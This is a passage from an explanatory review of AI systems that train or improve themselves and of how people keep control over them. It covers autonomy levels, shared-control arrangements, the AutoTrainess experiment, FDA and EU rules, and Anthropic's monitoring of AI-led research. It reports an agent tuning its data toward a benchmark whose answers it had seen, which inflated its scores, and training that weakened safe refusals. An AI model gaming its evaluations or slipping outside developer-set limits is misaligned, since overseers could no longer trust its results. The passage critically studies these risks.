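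The third system, from *Generative Agents* (2023), simulates the daily lives of a group of characters. Two or three times a day, the program draws conclusions from a character's recent memories and stores them as new memories. For example, it concludes that Klaus Mueller is passionate about research because he has spent hours on a research project, which helps him recognise that he shares an interest with Maria. Liu and van der Schaar count this as metacognition because the conclusions shape later plans, though they note that the system isn't mainly about acquiring problem-solving skills. It therefore provides little evidence about whether reflection helps an agent learn better.

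The three systems also differ in their models and tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of more control. Liu and van der Schaar acknowledge that their hypothesis still needs systematic study.

### The case for keeping people involved

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (December 2025), Meta researchers Weston and Foerster urge developers to build AI that does research with people rather than AI that improves itself autonomously, which they think is the wrong goal. The person and the system would jointly choose problems, create benchmarks, design and run experiments, and analyse errors.

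Weston and Foerster expect research to go faster when people and AI do it together, because AI can't yet do the whole job and the two are good at different things. Past advances came after many false starts, so a tool that makes researchers better should bring the next advance sooner. Developers improved coding models by training them specifically to code, and Weston and Foerster expect the same approach to produce better research partners. They also expect joint research to be safer, since people who take part in every step have more chances to steer it and to notice when a goal leaves out something they need.

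The argument about speed may not last. Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people in more and more areas, and at some point waiting for a person will slow the research down. The case for joint research would then depend on safety alone. They also expect joint research to lead eventually to a system that can improve itself, so they differ from supporters of autonomous self-improvement more about how to reach that goal than about the goal itself. They offer no experiment comparing joint research with autonomous research.

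Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, describe five levels of AI agent and argue that the highest should not be built at all. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths in the program. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code beyond any limits set in advance.

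Below the highest level of autonomy, developers decide which functions an agent has, so they can, for example, block all contact with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a way to contact them that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values, such as privacy, efficiency and safety, and concluded that some benefits grow with autonomy, but so do risks to safety, security and privacy. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and people discovered the error by comparing separate warning systems. Some of their opponents argue that fully autonomous AI could compensate for human irrationality or help solve problems such as hunger. The researchers reply that people should keep some control over even the most capable systems.

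Their evidence is a review of research and product claims, so it can't show how fast the risks grow from one level to the next. Their scale also measures control over actions, not learning. Voyager writes and runs its own code, as agents at the top level do, but it can act only inside a game. R-Zero's challenger only writes questions, which would put it near the bottom, yet those questions determine how the solver's weights change. A ban on the top level would therefore still allow much of self-directed training.

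The two sides are closer in practice than their papers' titles suggest. Liu and van der Schaar want agents to learn by trial and error only inside sandboxes until developers can monitor them continuously and step in.

### Three ways to divide control

Liu and van der Schaar reject both extremes. An agent with complete control might get stuck in useless practice or drift away from human values, while people who controlled everything would be too slow. They outline three arrangements in between, which for the mathematics assistant might look like this:

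| Arrangement | What people do | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared decisions | Agree each week's curriculum with the assistant | Proposes topics and reports results |
| Human limits with freedom inside them | Set the subject, the checker, the budget and any banned material | Chooses and writes all the practice |
| Gradual handover | Approve every batch at first, then fewer as the record grows | Takes over one kind of decision at a time |

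Having a teacher and the assistant decide together is worth the extra work only if it gives better results than either could get alone. To test this, researchers could train copies of the assistant for equal lengths of time on curricula chosen by the teacher, by the assistant, and by both together. Where the two disagreed, researchers should also train on both options to see whose choice was better. If the teacher almost always accepts the assistant's proposal, the assistant is effectively deciding alone.

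The limits people set on what an AI learns have to cover the harm they are worried about. Absolute Zero limited its tasks to short Python programs without risky packages, but its models gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after training. Restricting what a system practises doesn't limit the side effects of the practice, so people would also need to choose safety tests themselves, run them after each round of training, and be able to undo the round.

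**Gradual handover** requires a long record of harmless decisions. If reviewers check n randomly chosen decisions and find none harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful decisions is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 harmless decisions. This calculation assumes that the system and the kinds of decisions it makes stay the same, but training changes the system and each handover gives it new decisions to make. A perfect record of picking circle problems is weak evidence that the assistant will be safe when it first chooses its own training method. People would need a separate record for each kind of decision and a way to take back control.

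### A worked case: AutoTrainess

*AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested an arrangement close to one in which people set the limits and the AI makes its own choices within them. People gave an agent a small base model, one of seven target benchmarks, one graphics processor and ten hours to raise the model's score. The agent could choose or write the training data, decide what to fix next, and train the model as often as time allowed.

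It also had to follow procedures based on how experienced engineers work. After each round, it ran the benchmark's official scoring program and looked at 15 random examples. It then listed the main failures and classified each as a problem with the data, the training or how the model was run. A log recorded what it had tried and why. The researchers compared this setup with the same agent given only a command line.

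| Agent | Command line only | With the procedures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 23.2 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenCode | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash in OpenCode | 12.1 | 19.6 |

Codex and OpenCode are programs that let a model work as a coding agent. The base models averaged 7.5 before training, and the versions that their developers had trained to follow instructions averaged 51.1. The agents fell well short of the developers' results, though the developers weren't limited to ten hours on one processor.

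Human-designed procedures helped here, which is evidence against the idea that they mostly hold agents back. In OpenCode, they added 7.5 points for DeepSeek but only 3.6 for GPT-5.4, the stronger agent. This fits the idea that agents gradually outgrow fixed procedures, although two models are far too few to establish a trend.

The procedures also depended on one another. On one base model, the score was 32.6 with the full set and 26.7 with only the command line. Removing just the training procedure lowered the score to 20.2, and removing just the evaluation procedure lowered it to 24.0, so an incomplete set could be worse than none. In one run on a benchmark of medical conversations, the agent with the evaluation procedure wrote new examples for the weaknesses it had found, such as travel advice and safety information in several languages. Without the procedure, the agent mostly kept the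 same data and tried different random seeds and settings.

Better diagnosis explains only part of the gain. The agent went from training to testing 111 times and kept seven improvements when it had all the procedures, compared with 86 times and five improvements when it had only the command line. About 6% of attempts succeeded in each case, so much of the advantage may have come from making more attempts.

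People chose the target, and that choice had a large effect on what the agent learned. Many of its successful changes brought the training data, prompts or answer format closer to the benchmark. The agent also saw some of the benchmark's questions and reference answers, so the final scores probably overstate how much the models improved in general. None of the seven benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so an agent could follow every procedure and still make the model less safe without anyone noticing.

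### Rules for products that keep learning

Regulators already let some products change after approval within set limits, much as humans might set limits within which an AI chooses what to learn. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must normally get new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let makers submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, later changes that follow it need no new application.

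Under the FDA's final guidance for AI software, issued in December 2024, such a plan should describe the planned changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and assess their benefits and risks. The maker of a program that detects irregular heartbeats could plan to retrain it on new recordings and release a new version only if it reached fixed minimum test scores. The changes can be automatic but must stay within the device's intended use, so the program couldn't start diagnosing a different disease.

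The European Union's AI Act has similar provisions for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 15 requires providers of systems that go on learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. Training on pseudo-labels is an example of such a feedback loop. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial.

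The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The "digital omnibus", a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

Both sets of rules suit a product whose maker can say beforehand how it will change. The maker of an agent that invents its own goals would have trouble doing this, because nobody could list the changes in advance. The rules also don't cover most of the self-training in this field, which takes place in laboratories before any product exists.

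### How much AI development AI now leads

*When AI builds itself* (Favaro and Clark, 2026) reported in June that AI systems were taking over more of the work of building AI at Anthropic. In engineering, people still need to supply the goal but not the method. In research, Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. Full "recursive self-improvement" would mean that a system designs and develops its own successor without help, and Favaro and Clark wrote that "we are not there yet". *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that Anthropic also wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors.

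Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, tracks how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee it, and where the computing power goes. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and it did none of the work with full autonomy.

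These figures are themselves a kind of machine self-assessment. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, had Claude investigate how much AI contributed to them, and had a separate copy of Claude assign the levels. The figures also measure who does the work rather than who decides what a model should learn, and a person could choose every goal even if Claude led every task.

Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic too. In August, a monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system flags around 100,000 records of finished work each week, and about 50 reach a human reviewer, as IT之家 reports. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators the kind of access its own risk-assessment teams have, so they can verify its safety practices and report incidents.
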